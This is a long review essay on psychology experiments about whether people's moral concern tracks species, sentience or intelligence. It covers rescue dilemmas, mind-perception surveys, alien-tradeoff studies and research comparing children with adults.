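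This evidence is suggestive, but it is the weakest of the three lines, as the researchers themselves say. Each of the four groups had only about sixty people. Participants may have felt a special obligation to extraterrestrials, or found a clever monkey harder to imagine than a clever alien. The follow-up questions did not cover the capacity to suffer, so people may have thought Atlans feel more. Caviola and colleagues also measured how animal-like each species seemed but did not vary it. A more direct test would describe the same unfamiliar creature to everyone but call it an animal to only half of them.

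The bias was not reliably stronger for harming than for helping, although the researchers had also expected this, given how much harm to animals people accept in farming and research. The gap between monkeys and Atlans was 18.5 points for helping and 21.9 for harming, and the interaction was far from significant.

### From helping to harming

Loyalty is a much better reason for helping than for harming. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, but few people think she may kill the stranger's child to save her own. People who accept harm to animals that they would never accept to humans probably think animals have weaker protection against harm, no matter who is deciding.

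The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people have rights that nobody may violate, even to bring about more good overall. Philosophers call such limits deontological constraints. With animals, we should do whatever produces the best total result, even if that means sacrificing some of them. Nozick did not fully endorse this view, but others have found it attractive. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five, and Shelly Kagan, who rejects the view, expected most people to say the same about rabbits.

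*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do in ten experiments with 4,662 people. Most of the experiments had victims and beneficiaries of the same kind, because someone who thinks that animals have strong rights but lower status might still agree to kill an animal to save a human. The standard case was the vaccine dilemma from the comparison of puppies and unconscious patients, in which ten die to save 100. Participants rated this from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 meaning neither.

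| Who dies to save more of the same kind | Humans | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten to save 100, by vaccine research | 2.85 | 4.33 (pandas) to 4.85 (pigs) |
| One pushed off a footbridge to save five | 2.86 | 3.95 (zebras) |
| One killed by diverting a trolley from five | 4.19 | 5.03 (zebras) |
| Own brothers, or own dogs | 3.32 | 4.22 |
| Strangers, or unfamiliar dogs | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| Severely impaired humans, or chimpanzees | 3.47 | 4.43 |
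| Permanently unconscious patients, or puppies | 3.10 | 3.80 |

In the vaccine experiment, which had 905 participants, 65% said that killing ten humans would never be right, however many humans it saved. For animals, the share ranged from 25% for pigs to 39% for squirrels. So people protect animals less than humans, but many still don't judge the killing of animals only by the number of lives saved.

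In a separate experiment, 142 people answered a bare question about whether it is right to kill ten to save 100. Only 4.2% thought it right to kill humans to save pigs, while 51.4% thought it right to kill humans to save humans. Killing pigs was acceptable to 80.3% if it saved pigs and to 85.9% if it saved humans. Because the beneficiary made so little difference when the victims were pigs, people seem to accept killing pigs mostly because they give pigs weak protection, and much less because of the importance of the humans who would be saved.

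People might also accept sacrificing animals because they care more about the overall outcome when animals are involved. To test this, the researchers gave 113 people ten dilemmas about either humans or pigs. In half of them, the harm produced a net benefit, such as killing one to save five. In the other half it did not, such as killing five to save one, and a selfish reward like money tempted the agent to do it. Someone who cares only about outcomes condemns the harm only in the second half, while someone who rejects harm as such condemns it in both.

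The researchers converted the ratings into probabilities of condemning the act. W is the probability of condemning wasteful harm, and B is the probability of condemning beneficial harm. Concern for outcomes is U = W − B, and rejection of harm is D = B / (1 − U). Putting the average ratings into these formulas gives a D of about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, and a U of about 0.25 for humans and 0.34 for pigs. The difference in D was large and clearly significant. The difference in U was not significant (p = 0.07), but the sample was so small that this is poor evidence of no difference. The safe conclusion is that a weaker objection to harming pigs explains most of the effect.

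The effect also appeared in people's behaviour. The researchers told 200 people at the University of Oxford about a planned (in fact fictitious) programme of painful experiments on 50 infants or 50 young pigs, which would help thousands of the same kind. Participants could write arguments for a group that opposed the programme, and could donate from their £3 payment. For infants, 38% wrote something, compared with 19% for pigs, and the average donation was 52 pence, compared with 21 pence.

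Closeness did not explain the difference. In the experiment with brothers and dogs, people felt far closer to their own dogs than to human strangers (7.45 against 2.67 on a nine-point scale), but still thought it less wrong to sacrifice one of the dogs. This is consistent with the case of the pet and the tourist, where the person choosing has a bond with only one of the two. In the experiment, the one who dies and the five who live are all brothers or all one's own dogs, so the bond applies to both sides and its effects may cancel out.

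### Impaired and unconscious patients

The experiments with impaired humans come closest to separating the effect of species from that of the capacities that might matter morally. In one, 233 people read the vaccine dilemma about either chimpanzees or severely cognitively impaired patients. Participants were told that the patients were less intelligent than the chimpanzees and that both could feel physical and emotional pain. They largely accepted this, rating the chimpanzees higher on cognitive capacity (6.01 against 3.74 on a nine-point scale) and the two about equal in the capacity to suffer. They still judged it clearly more wrong to sacrifice the patients than the chimpanzees.

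If people objected to harm based on sentience, the two ratings would have been about equal, and if they objected based on cognitive capacity, they would have protected the chimpanzees more. This is good evidence that something else about being human matters to people, but not proof that species alone does, because patients have relatives and many people would worry about what such research might lead to.

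To test sentience by itself, another experiment kept the species constant. Its 625 participants considered the vaccine dilemma with Atlans, who either could or could not feel pleasure, pain and emotions, and had either advanced or basic cognitive capacity. Participants thought it slightly more wrong to sacrifice the cognitively advanced Atlans (about 3.9 against 4.4). Whether the Atlans could feel made practically no difference to their judgments.

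This result is weaker evidence against the view that concern follows sentience than it appears, because the vaccine dilemma has the same drawback here as with the puppies and the unconscious patients. Sentience increases both the harm of the sacrifice and its benefit, so a person could care a great deal about sentience and still give the same rating in both cases. Experiments in which humans benefit from the harm avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Caviola and colleagues cite Sytsma and Machery (2012), who found no difference between harming sentient and non-sentient beings for the benefit of humans, and Nijssen and colleagues (2019), who found people less willing to sacrifice robots that had feelings.

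In the comparison of puppies with permanently unconscious patients, participants judged harming the patients to be more wrong, even though they said harming a puppy would be more unpleasant (7.73 against 6.91 on a nine-point scale). In most of the other experiments, people judged the harms they were more reluctant to do as more wrong. Here the moral judgment seems to have come from something like a rule about human beings rather than from how bad the harm felt to imagine.

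Some participants did not fully believe the description, however. Patients who can feel nothing should have scored 1 for the capacity to suffer, but they averaged 3.32. That is far below the 7.90 for puppies, so disbelief cannot explain why people protected the patients more, but it means the experiment did not quite compare beings with feelings to beings without any.

The more people thought a being could suffer, the more averse they were to harming it, in all six experiments that measured this. These are correlations, and part of the reason could be that hating the idea of harming an animal leads people to think it can feel more pain.

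### How much of the hybrid view survives

Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people are "deontological all the way down", and that the hybrid view is therefore not the commonsense view. On their account, which they call Multi-level Weighted Deontology, people apply constraints against harm to every kind of being, but the constraints weaken as the being's status falls. Unlike the hybrid view, this explains why many people object to sacrificing a few animals to save more animals, and why they protect dogs somewhat more than pigs. People even seemed to apply a very weak constraint to destroying objects. In an experiment with 557 people, the average rating for destroying ten paintings or chairs to save 100 was 5.83, compared with 4.70 for killing animals and 3.28 for killing humans.

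People did not give the full 7 even to breaking ten chairs, so some of the distance between 7 and the ratings for animals must come from how they use the scale. Animals scored well below chairs, though, so scale use cannot explain all of it. The averages may also hide differences between individuals, since a mixture of people who follow the hybrid view and people who would never sacrifice an animal could produce a middling score that few of them share. Kahane and Caviola acknowledge that some participants were more absolutist and others more utilitarian than their account suggests.

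Kagan's guess about the rabbits was also more accurate than Kahane and Caviola's conclusion implies. Four in five participants thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 when the question was abstract. Kahane and Caviola think that concrete cases evoke stronger feelings against harm. That is plausible, but the hybrid view still describes much of what people say about pigs in general. It is a fair approximation of most people's judgments, though the weighted view is a better one.

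None of this shows that the hybrid view is false. Its defenders can no longer claim a presumption in its favour on the grounds that everyone already holds it, but they could still argue for it in other ways, for example by claiming that only autonomous beings can have rights. Nozick himself would not have been surprised, since he suspected that there might be constraints on harming animals, but looser ones than those on harming people.

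The weighted view places animals below humans but leaves open whether the gap is small or enormous. Kahane and Caviola think the gap would be considerably smaller if people could set aside their biases. That claim depends on whether the origin of an intuition can count against it.

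## Ratings of who can feel and who matters

We can learn little about sentience from the rescue experiments, because Caviola and colleagues did not vary it. Psychologists who do study sentience have mostly asked people to rate how much each being on a list can feel and think, and how much it matters morally. These ratings generally rise and fall together, and the capacity to feel is usually the best predictor of how much a being matters to people. Alone, these results would suggest that most people care about sentience and that species has little effect on their moral concern.

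In a 2025 survey by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 American adults each rated a random half of a list of 26 beings and things, shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. The list included an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, an ant, a river, a rock and fourteen artificial systems. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far each could experience pain and pleasure, how wrong it would be to harm it, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also rated its ability to plan and to control itself. The adult human averaged 96.9 for the ability to feel pain and pleasure and 95.4 for the two moral questions combined. The rock had the lowest average on the moral questions, at 11.7.

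Rating studies have an advantage over the rescue dilemmas because people judge chimpanzees, cats and ants as they believe them to be, and don't have to imagine a chimpanzee with exactly the mind of an impaired human. But these beings differ in many ways at once, as the woman and the chimpanzee in the burning research station did, and asking about more of them does not remove the problem.

### Experience and agency

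The idea that people see minds in terms of feeling and thinking comes mostly from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Visitors to their website compared thirteen characters: a seven-week fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey had one question, such as which of two characters was more capable of feeling pain, and the visitor answered it for all 78 pairs. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, which covered eighteen mental capacities and six personal judgments.

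The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. If the characters who score high on hunger also score high on fear, for example, the two capacities probably reflect one underlying dimension. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. One, which the researchers called experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities. The other, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the ability to recognise emotions. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

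Experience is close to sentience as defined here, and agency is close to cognitive capacity, but neither match is exact. According to Gray, Gray and Wegner's supporting material, consciousness belonged almost equally to both dimensions. Weisman and colleagues later tested the scheme in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* by deriving the groupings from people's answers about individual beings. They found three clusters, which Neuroscience News, in *Probing How Americans Think About Mental Life*, summarises as body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride) and mind (memory, vision). Sentience spans the first two, since pain and guilt both feel bad.

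Gray, Gray and Wegner's most influential conclusion was that people connect agency with responsibility and experience with rights. When respondents were asked which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Squaring these correlations shows that experience accounts for about 72% of the variation between characters and agency for about 7%. When respondents were asked which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the correlations were 0.82 for agency and 0.22 for experience. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) later made the much stronger claim that all moral judgment rests on perceiving minds.

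The 2007 data do not support so strong a claim. The survey asked respondents how painful they would find it to harm a character. That is a question about their own feelings, which can differ from their moral judgments, as they did with the puppies and the unconscious patients. Another survey asked which of two characters people would save if both were about to be destroyed. This is the closest the study comes to a rescue dilemma, and the answers were related to agency as well as experience. The correlations also rest on only thirteen characters, most of them human.

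### Six countries

Most respondents to the 2007 surveys were white and Christian, and later work on the subject also relied largely on Western participants. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, recruited 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines through Toloka, an online platform for paid tasks. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. Finding this in such different countries makes it hard to dismiss the link with sentience as a Western peculiarity.

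"Most strongly" needs care. Jaeger and Bosten were testing the hypothesis that sentience matters more than agency and other abilities. That hypothesis could be true even if sentience matters no more than species, which is not a mental capacity. People's ratings of sentience and these other abilities also tend to be correlated. Myers, Preston and Sanborn's *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* found a correlation of 0.63 in one study and 0.82 in another. When predictors are this closely correlated, a modest difference in how well people answer the questions can determine which one appears stronger.

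The direction of influence is uncertain as well, since someone may think that pigs feel little because she eats them.

Ladak and colleagues avoided some of these problems by analysing the fourteen artificial systems in their survey separately from the other entities. None of these systems is human or even alive, so species cannot explain why people cared more about some than others. Among them, perceived feeling had more than twice as much effect on moral concern as agency did. Concern varied little, from 4.9 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, a robotic puppy sold as a companion, but the result is still decent evidence that perceived feeling has some effect independent of species.

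Participants in the same survey thought Jennie slightly more capable of feeling than the river, yet they gave the river far more moral concern. This is evidence that moral concern doesn't depend only on the perceived ability to feel. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger study. Of 41 cultural groups of students, only 21 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. An old forest has no feelings and isn't human, so neither sentience nor loyalty to one's species can explain a high ranking for it.

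### Status without consciousness

People may value rivers and forests for the sake of the animals and humans who depend on them. To test whether people think a being without a mind can matter, researchers need to ask directly about the connection between having a mind and mattering. Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) did this with 1,493 people and reported the results in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* and its online data explorer, *Minds Matter*. The main survey had 1,143 respondents. The researchers explored 30% of their answers freely and tested preregistered predictions on the other 70%. A follow-up with the remaining 350 people replicated the key findings.

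They asked respondents directly how consciousness relates to moral status, gave them moral dilemmas, and had them attribute both properties to a wide range of entities. Combining these methods makes sense because people's general views often differ from their judgments about particular cases. For example, a person may agree that only conscious beings can be wronged but still refuse to let anyone experiment on an unconscious patient.

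*The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* reports that respondents strongly associated consciousness with moral status but treated it as neither necessary nor sufficient. They gave moral status to some things they considered unconscious, and did not give it to everything they considered conscious.

These two departures do not count equally against the sentience hypothesis. Consciousness is broader than sentience, since a creature that saw colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious but not sentient. A respondent could deny that creature moral status and still believe that every sentient being has some. But a being with no consciousness has no feelings, so people who give it moral status, as Kahane and Caviola's participants did with the unconscious patients, are giving status without sentience. Some respondents may have had the interests of relatives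 or owners in mind, however, because the idea of mattering for one's own sake is hard to convey in a survey.

Respondents also fell into distinct groups according to how they made their decisions, and their backgrounds helped predict which group they were in. As with the judgments about sacrificing animals, an average may therefore describe few of the people behind it. Jaeger and Wilks, in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, distinguish between influences on moral concern that lie in the being (its species, its apparent intelligence) and those that lie in the person judging it (empathy, political orientation). Some of the people who took Hirschhorn and colleagues' survey were unpaid volunteers, and people who volunteer for a questionnaire about consciousness may well give consciousness more weight than others do.

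### How many aliens without it are worth ten with it?

Ratings, like the seven-point scales in the rescue studies, show who matters more but not how much more. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the difference in three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. They also changed what participants knew about the beings, which a survey of ordinary animals cannot do.

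Participants read about pairs of alien species that were the same except for a detail or two. In one pair, for instance, only one species could tell apart very similar shades of red. In each story, a fire trapped a group of each species, and participants chose which group to save. They then rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100. The researchers did not define "conscious" because they wanted to know what people mean by it.

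The group with the feature always had ten members, and the first participant also saw ten in the other group. If that participant saved the aliens with the feature, the next one saw eleven without it, and if not, nine. Each later choice moved the number up or down by one in the same way, a procedure called a staircase. The number rises while most people prefer the aliens with the feature and falls once there are enough of the others that most people switch, so in a long chain it hovers around the point where opinion divides evenly. Mazor and colleagues used the average over the later part of the chain as an exchange rate.

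The table gives the rates from their second experiment, in which 212 people formed two chains. A rate of 10 means the feature made no difference.

| What the ten aliens have and the others lack | Number of the others worth as much as the ten |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart | 16.20 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
| Remove a fleck of dirt that they see in a mirror | 12.57 |
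| DNA with the same four bases as human DNA | 12.18 |
| Eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.08 |
| Red blood, not yellow | 10.89 |
| Two limbs, not five | 10.07 |
| Hide after someone catches them stealing | 9.72 |

Ten aliens with fine visual discrimination counted as much as about 16 without it, and ten with human-type DNA counted as much as about 12 without it. The third experiment repeated the second with 390 people and a plan registered in advance. For every feature except the number of limbs and hiding, it again took more than 10 aliens without the feature to count as much as 10 with it.

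An exchange rate like this describes respondents as a group. Someone who would save the aliens with human-type DNA over any number of others moves the staircase by one step, the same as someone who barely prefers them. We therefore cannot tell from the rates whether most people gave a feature a little extra weight or a minority gave it enormous weight.

People's judgments of how conscious the aliens were correlated closely with these rates. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.73 across all eight features and 0.99 when mirror self-recognition and hiding were left out. Participants took recognising oneself in a mirror as the strongest sign of consciousness, but gave it less moral weight than telling shades of red apart. Mazor and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the Kantian idea that self-awareness gives a being its worth.

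It is less clear that the results favour sentience. Seeing fine differences in colour is a cognitive ability, and it is neither pleasant nor painful. Participants may have inferred from it that the aliens had a richer inner life, including a greater capacity to suffer, but nobody asked them. The first experiment included a feature closer to sentience. One species would endure uncomfortable cold for sweeter berries and tended to look away from angry faces when in a bad mood. Its rate was 12.0, compared with 14.4 for visual richness, although the chains in that experiment had only ten people each, too few for the rates to settle. Both species in that pair had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed in how finely they evaluated things, so participants never had to choose between a creature that could suffer and one that could not.

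The DNA result matters most for the question of species. An alien with human-type DNA is no more a member of our species than any other alien, so participants gave it extra weight because it resembled us. They may have valued it more because they thought creatures built like us are more likely to be conscious. In both of the larger experiments, participants who saved the aliens with human-type DNA also rated them as more conscious, while those who saved the other group saw no difference.

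That pattern has other explanations, as the researchers recognise. Participants who let the human-like aliens die might have told themselves afterwards that the two minds were equivalent. Religious convictions could produce both the belief and the choice. Mazor and colleagues therefore ran another preregistered experiment to test whether beliefs about consciousness explain the moral effect of human-like biology, and found no evidence that they do. Their paper's abstract nevertheless states that such beliefs "partly explain" it. The preregistered test is stronger evidence, and it leaves the extra moral weight given to human-type DNA unexplained. That extra weight could be a weak form of the preference for humans that appears in the rescue dilemmas.

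### Dangerous animals and distant relatives

People thought the aliens' hiding after stealing was a sign of consciousness, but gave them no moral credit for it. One possible reason is that hiding made them seem sly. *Cruel nature* (Piazza and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies in which people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, and this effect was independent of how much the animals could feel and how intelligent they were. It depended on the animals' disposition rather than their power to act on it, and mainly reflected concern about harm to humans.

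Neither the sentience hypothesis nor the cognitive capacity hypothesis predicts this. Nor does the species hypothesis, as defined earlier, because snakes and rabbits are equally non-human. But the finding still gives human interests a special place in a different way, because how much an animal matters depends on them. Leach (2020), in *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, lists benevolence, agency and experience as traits that research has linked to views about how we should treat animals.

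Moral concern may also follow evolutionary distance. Miralles and colleagues (2019) had about 3,500 people choose between photographs of different organisms. The longer ago an organism's ancestors parted from ours, the less empathy and compassion people felt for it. This could be a graded version of speciesism, with concern fading as creatures become less like us. But our close relatives, such as apes, also seem to feel more than distant ones, such as insects, so evolutionary distance and perceived sentience predict very similar responses to real organisms.

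Most of the other proposed influences are hard to separate in the same way. We often find animals that look like us cute, credit them with minds and avoid eating them. *Animal Images Database*, which presents 120 pictures for studies of how people see animals, predicted that similarity to humans, cuteness, mind, dangerousness and edibility would each affect moral worth. It noted that nobody had yet tested all five together on a large set of animals.

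### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

Ratings suggest that people's concern follows sentience, and rescue choices suggest that it follows species. An invented example shows how the same people could produce both results. Suppose that everyone's concern for a being is half its sentience, on a scale from 0 to 100, plus 30 points if it is human:

concern = 0.5 × sentience + 30 if human

| Being (invented figures) | Sentience | Concern |
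|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 77.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 85 | 42.5 |
| Dog | 80 | 40 |
| Chicken | 55 | 27.5 |
| Ant | 20 | 10 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who collected these ratings would find a correlation of about 0.92 between sentience and concern, so sentience would seem to account for 85% of the variation. If another researcher asked the same people to choose between a human and a chimpanzee, both rated 85 for sentience, the human would be ahead by 72.5 to 42.5. No animal could overtake an ordinary human, since even one rated 100 for sentience would get only 50 points for concern.

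The correlation is high because the list ranges from a rock to a human and only one of the six entries gets the bonus. The 0.92 does not measure the importance of sentience relative to species. The straight line that best fits the six points rises by 0.66 points of concern for each point of sentience, although the rule adds only 0.5. The only human on the list is also the most sentient being, so the line's slope includes part of the bonus for being human.

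The correlation also depends on who is on the list. Adding a permanently unconscious patient, rated 0 for sentience and 30 for concern, lowers it to 0.81 even though nobody's values have changed. Researchers who choose mostly ordinary animals and healthy people will tend to find that sentience explains nearly all the differences in concern, while those who include unusual humans will find that it explains less.

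Myers, Preston and Sanborn measured minds and species together in a study of 163 British students. The students compared seven victims in pairs: a person, an orangutan, a dog, a cow, an octopus, a pigeon and an ant. Half of them imagined criminals who would kill their victims painlessly, and the other half imagined criminals who would torture their victims and let them go. The students judged which criminal they would rather stop, which act was worse, who was more evil and who deserved more punishment. They then rated how well each victim could think and feel.

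For torture, how much people thought the victim could feel was enough to explain their judgments. The data were about five times more likely under a model that used perceived feeling alone than under one that also considered whether the victim was human. For killing, a model that considered whether the victim was human did far better than one that did not. Perceived intelligence made no reliable difference to either judgment.

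This could explain much of the conflict. The rescue studies with chimpanzees were about a fatal disease, and in Myers and colleagues' study, being human made the clearest difference when the harm was killing. The researchers did not ask the students to choose between giving painkillers to a human and to an animal in equal pain, but the result for torture suggests that species would matter less in that choice.

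The difference between killing and torture was small, however, as Myers and colleagues stress. For killing and torture together, being human added an estimated 0.12 points to condemnation, while each additional point of perceived feeling on a five-point scale added 0.46. In an earlier study with 22 victims, eleven of them human, being human also made students more inclined to say that killing was worse than torture, even after accounting for what they thought the victims could think and feel. But they judged torture worse than killing for seven of the eleven humans, including the baby, the bus driver and themselves. The study of separate harms had only one human victim, an unspecified "person". Any extra weight the students gave to killing that person might come from the person being human, or from anything else that an ordinary person has and an orangutan lacks.

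## Children, adults and different cultures

Nearly all the participants in the rescue experiments were American adults. They may have been born with their preference for humans, learned it from their society, or both. To find out, psychologists have given similar dilemmas to children and surveyed people in many countries. Children put humans first much less than adults do. The surveys reach far more people, but most of the surveys cannot separate the effect of species from the effect of mental capacity.

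### Sinking boats

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, recruited 622 people and used the answers of 554. In the main study, 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults imagined two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. None of the passengers could swim, and participants could save one boat or say they couldn't decide. The simplest dilemmas had one passenger in each boat.

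| Choice | Who answered | Saved the person | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Person or dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Person or pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Person or pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

In other dilemmas, one boat held two, ten or 100 passengers. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. The paper's abstract says that "almost all" adults would save the person in such cases, but the 61% figure doesn't support that. Most of the children also saved ten pigs over one person.

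The researchers combined the seven dilemmas about each animal into one score, weighting each dilemma by log₂(2x), where x is the number of passengers in the fuller boat. Saving a person rather than one dog earned 1 point, and saving a person rather than 100 dogs earned 7.64. Someone who always chose humans scored 14.96, and someone who gave the two species equal value scored 0. Children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 and 12.3. The children's average for dogs combines very different views, since about a third of them saved the person in the one-to-one choice and more than a quarter saved the dog.

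The children may only have been saying which animals they liked, so in a smaller study Wilks and colleagues asked 61 children and 64 adults which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. The children's scores rose slightly, to 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, but were still far below the adults' 10.66 and 12.02.

Researchers in Poland repeated the comparison with a different task. They showed 170 children aged six to nine a train heading towards Lego figures on two tracks and asked which way it should go. They showed 178 adults photographs of the figures online. With one figure on each track, 58% of the children and 83% of the adults spared the human rather than the dog. When the animal was a chimpanzee, 72% of the children and 89% of the adults spared the human. The Polish children put humans first more often than the American children had, but less often than the Polish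 adults.

Beliefs about animal minds do not seem to explain the age difference. American children and adults gave similar ratings for the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs and for their capacity to feel. On a scale from 1 to 4, Polish children rated humans' capacity to feel 0.65 points above chimpanzees', compared with 0.22 points for adults, although the adults' ratings were so close to the top of the scale that a larger gap may have been hidden. If people's concern followed sentience as they perceived it, the Polish children should have favoured humans over chimpanzees more than the adults did, but they favoured them less.

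### The magical snowfall

Children could put humans first less often than adults because they give less weight to species or to intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, designed a story to separate these explanations and told it to 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards. The children in both countries were aged six to ten.

In the story, a magical snowfall long ago randomly made some people and monkeys much cleverer and others much less clever, and their descendants inherited the change. The clever ones can speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future, and the others can't. A picture showed the clever individuals of both species in one colour and the less clever ones in another. The researchers told participants that a person and a monkey of the same colour were exactly as smart as each other, and that all the individuals could feel emotions and physical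 pain equally and could easily survive on their own. They excluded participants who failed a comprehension question twice.

Participants then chose between sinking boats, as in the earlier study. In the table, −1 means everyone saved the person, 1 means everyone saved the monkey, and "can't decide" counts as 0.

| Who is in the boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
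|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person, equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person, equally less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person, clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

In all ten comparisons, children leaned less towards the person than adults did. The difference was significant in nine, though a few of the Spanish results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two rows with equal minds matter most. If children differed from adults only in caring less about intelligence, the two groups would have answered alike in those rows, but they did not. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist.

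The averages and standard deviations for the American sample are enough to work out how many people gave each answer. When the person and the monkey were both clever, 42 of the 64 adults saved the person, 2 saved the monkey and 20 couldn't decide. Of the 58 children, 21 saved the person, 13 saved the monkey and 24 couldn't decide. So the children didn't prefer monkeys, but they disagreed with one another much more than the adults did. When the monkey was cleverer than any person, 37 children saved it, compared with 17 adults.

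That last result suggests that children do value intelligence, at least in large amounts. When choosing between two people, Spanish children tended to save the cleverer one, while American children showed no preference. The Spanish children were older on average (8.5 years versus 6.7), so the difference may come from age rather than culture.

The Spanish participants also chose between one individual and five. When one person faced five monkeys, the scores of children and adults no longer differed significantly in any of the four dilemmas, although children were again slightly more inclined to save the monkeys in each. Caviola and colleagues find this hard to interpret. The gap may have shrunk because numbers swayed the adults more. When the choice was between one clever person and five less clever people, adults clearly preferred to save the five (0.53), but children only leaned that way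 (0.17). In all four dilemmas, going from one monkey to five also shifted adults' answers towards the monkeys more than it shifted children's. If adults care more about numbers, adding monkeys will shrink the age gap even if the two groups still differ about species.

Those answers also show how modest the preference for humans can be. When the choice was between one clever person and five equally clever monkeys, the Spanish adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys (0.16). Even when the monkeys were less clever, the adults leaned only slightly towards the person (−0.15). They look far less partial to humans than the Americans who saved one person over 100 dogs. Both the samples and the instructions differed, and participants who have just read that monkeys feel as much as people may give monkeys more weight than usual.

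As in the chimpanzee dilemmas, the species also differed in other ways. Caviola and colleagues list lifespan, well-being, harmfulness and similarity to humans among the differences they did not control for. Participants may also have pictured the "person" differently. Wilks and colleagues suspect that children would favour humans more if the humans were children too. The adults answered on their own (online, in the American study), while a researcher read the questions to the American children over a video call, so the children could have been more anxious to please.

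### Why children and adults differ

Wilks and colleagues suggest that the strong preference for humans is a "socially acquired" ideology that people absorb as they notice how their society uses animals. They accept that a weaker preference may appear early, as their participants' answers about pigs suggest. The nine-year-olds in their sample did not put humans first reliably more often than the five-year-olds did, so Wilks and colleagues expect most of the change to come in adolescence.

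Two studies of attitudes towards farm animals fit this timing. *The development of speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022) compared 479 people in three age groups and found that children aged nine to eleven were less speciesist than young or older adults. *How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (McGuire, Fry and Faber, 2025) found that 89 adolescents, with an average age of 13.5, were more speciesist than 113 adults. If both results hold up, speciesism rises steeply in the early teens and then eases. Learning could produce this pattern if young people adopt a rule enthusiastically and later find exceptions to it.

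A tendency that appears late is not necessarily learned, however, since unlearned traits such as beards also appear late. None of these researchers followed the same children as they grew up. Today's nine-year-olds may reach forty and still differ from today's adults, because they have grown up with different ideas about animals. Wilks and colleagues found that older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did, and they suspect that attitudes to animal welfare have changed between generations.

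Learning to eat meat is probably part of the reason people put humans before animals. Children are less likely than adults to class farm animals as food, and McGuire and colleagues found that they also judge eating meat less acceptable. Adults who eat bacon have a motive to think that pigs matter little, while young children in cities may not know how pigs are made into bacon. But eating meat cannot be the whole explanation, because American adults don't eat dogs or monkeys and still put humans before both.

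Closeness to animals has a clear effect within each age group. American children who regularly spent time with dogs scored −2.26 on the scale for dogs, which means they favoured the dogs on average, while other children scored 2.40. But regular contact can't explain the gap between children and adults, because 69% of the adults in the study had it and only 45% of the children did. Children may still form stronger bonds with the animals they know, or learn from cartoons and picture books to think of animals as friends, but Wilks and colleagues didn't measure either of these.

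Children may also see animals as vulnerable. According to Caviola and colleagues, Hussar and Harris (2018) found that most children judged violence against an animal to be worse than hurting another child. In the snowfall study, American children were slightly more willing to save a monkey over a clever person when the monkey was less clever, which could suggest pity. But that difference was not significant, and the Spanish children showed no such pattern. Both groups were also most willing to save the cleverest monkey, which pity does not easily explain.

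Another suggestion is that children like to treat everyone equally. If so, they should have chosen "can't decide" more often than adults, whoever was in the boats. They did when the person and the monkey were equally clever. But when the choice was between a clever person and a less clever one, only 12 of the 58 American children couldn't decide, compared with 26 of the 64 adults. A general preference for equality therefore explains little of the difference.

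Careless or confused answers are a bigger worry. Children who pick a boat at random pull the average towards 0, which would look like a weaker preference for humans. The American children split 23 to 23 between the clever person and the less clever one, as random choices would produce. But random choices cannot explain why the same children favoured the cleverest monkey, or why the children in the earlier study distinguished between dogs and pigs. Random answers may have made the age gap look larger than it is, but they are unlikely to have created it.

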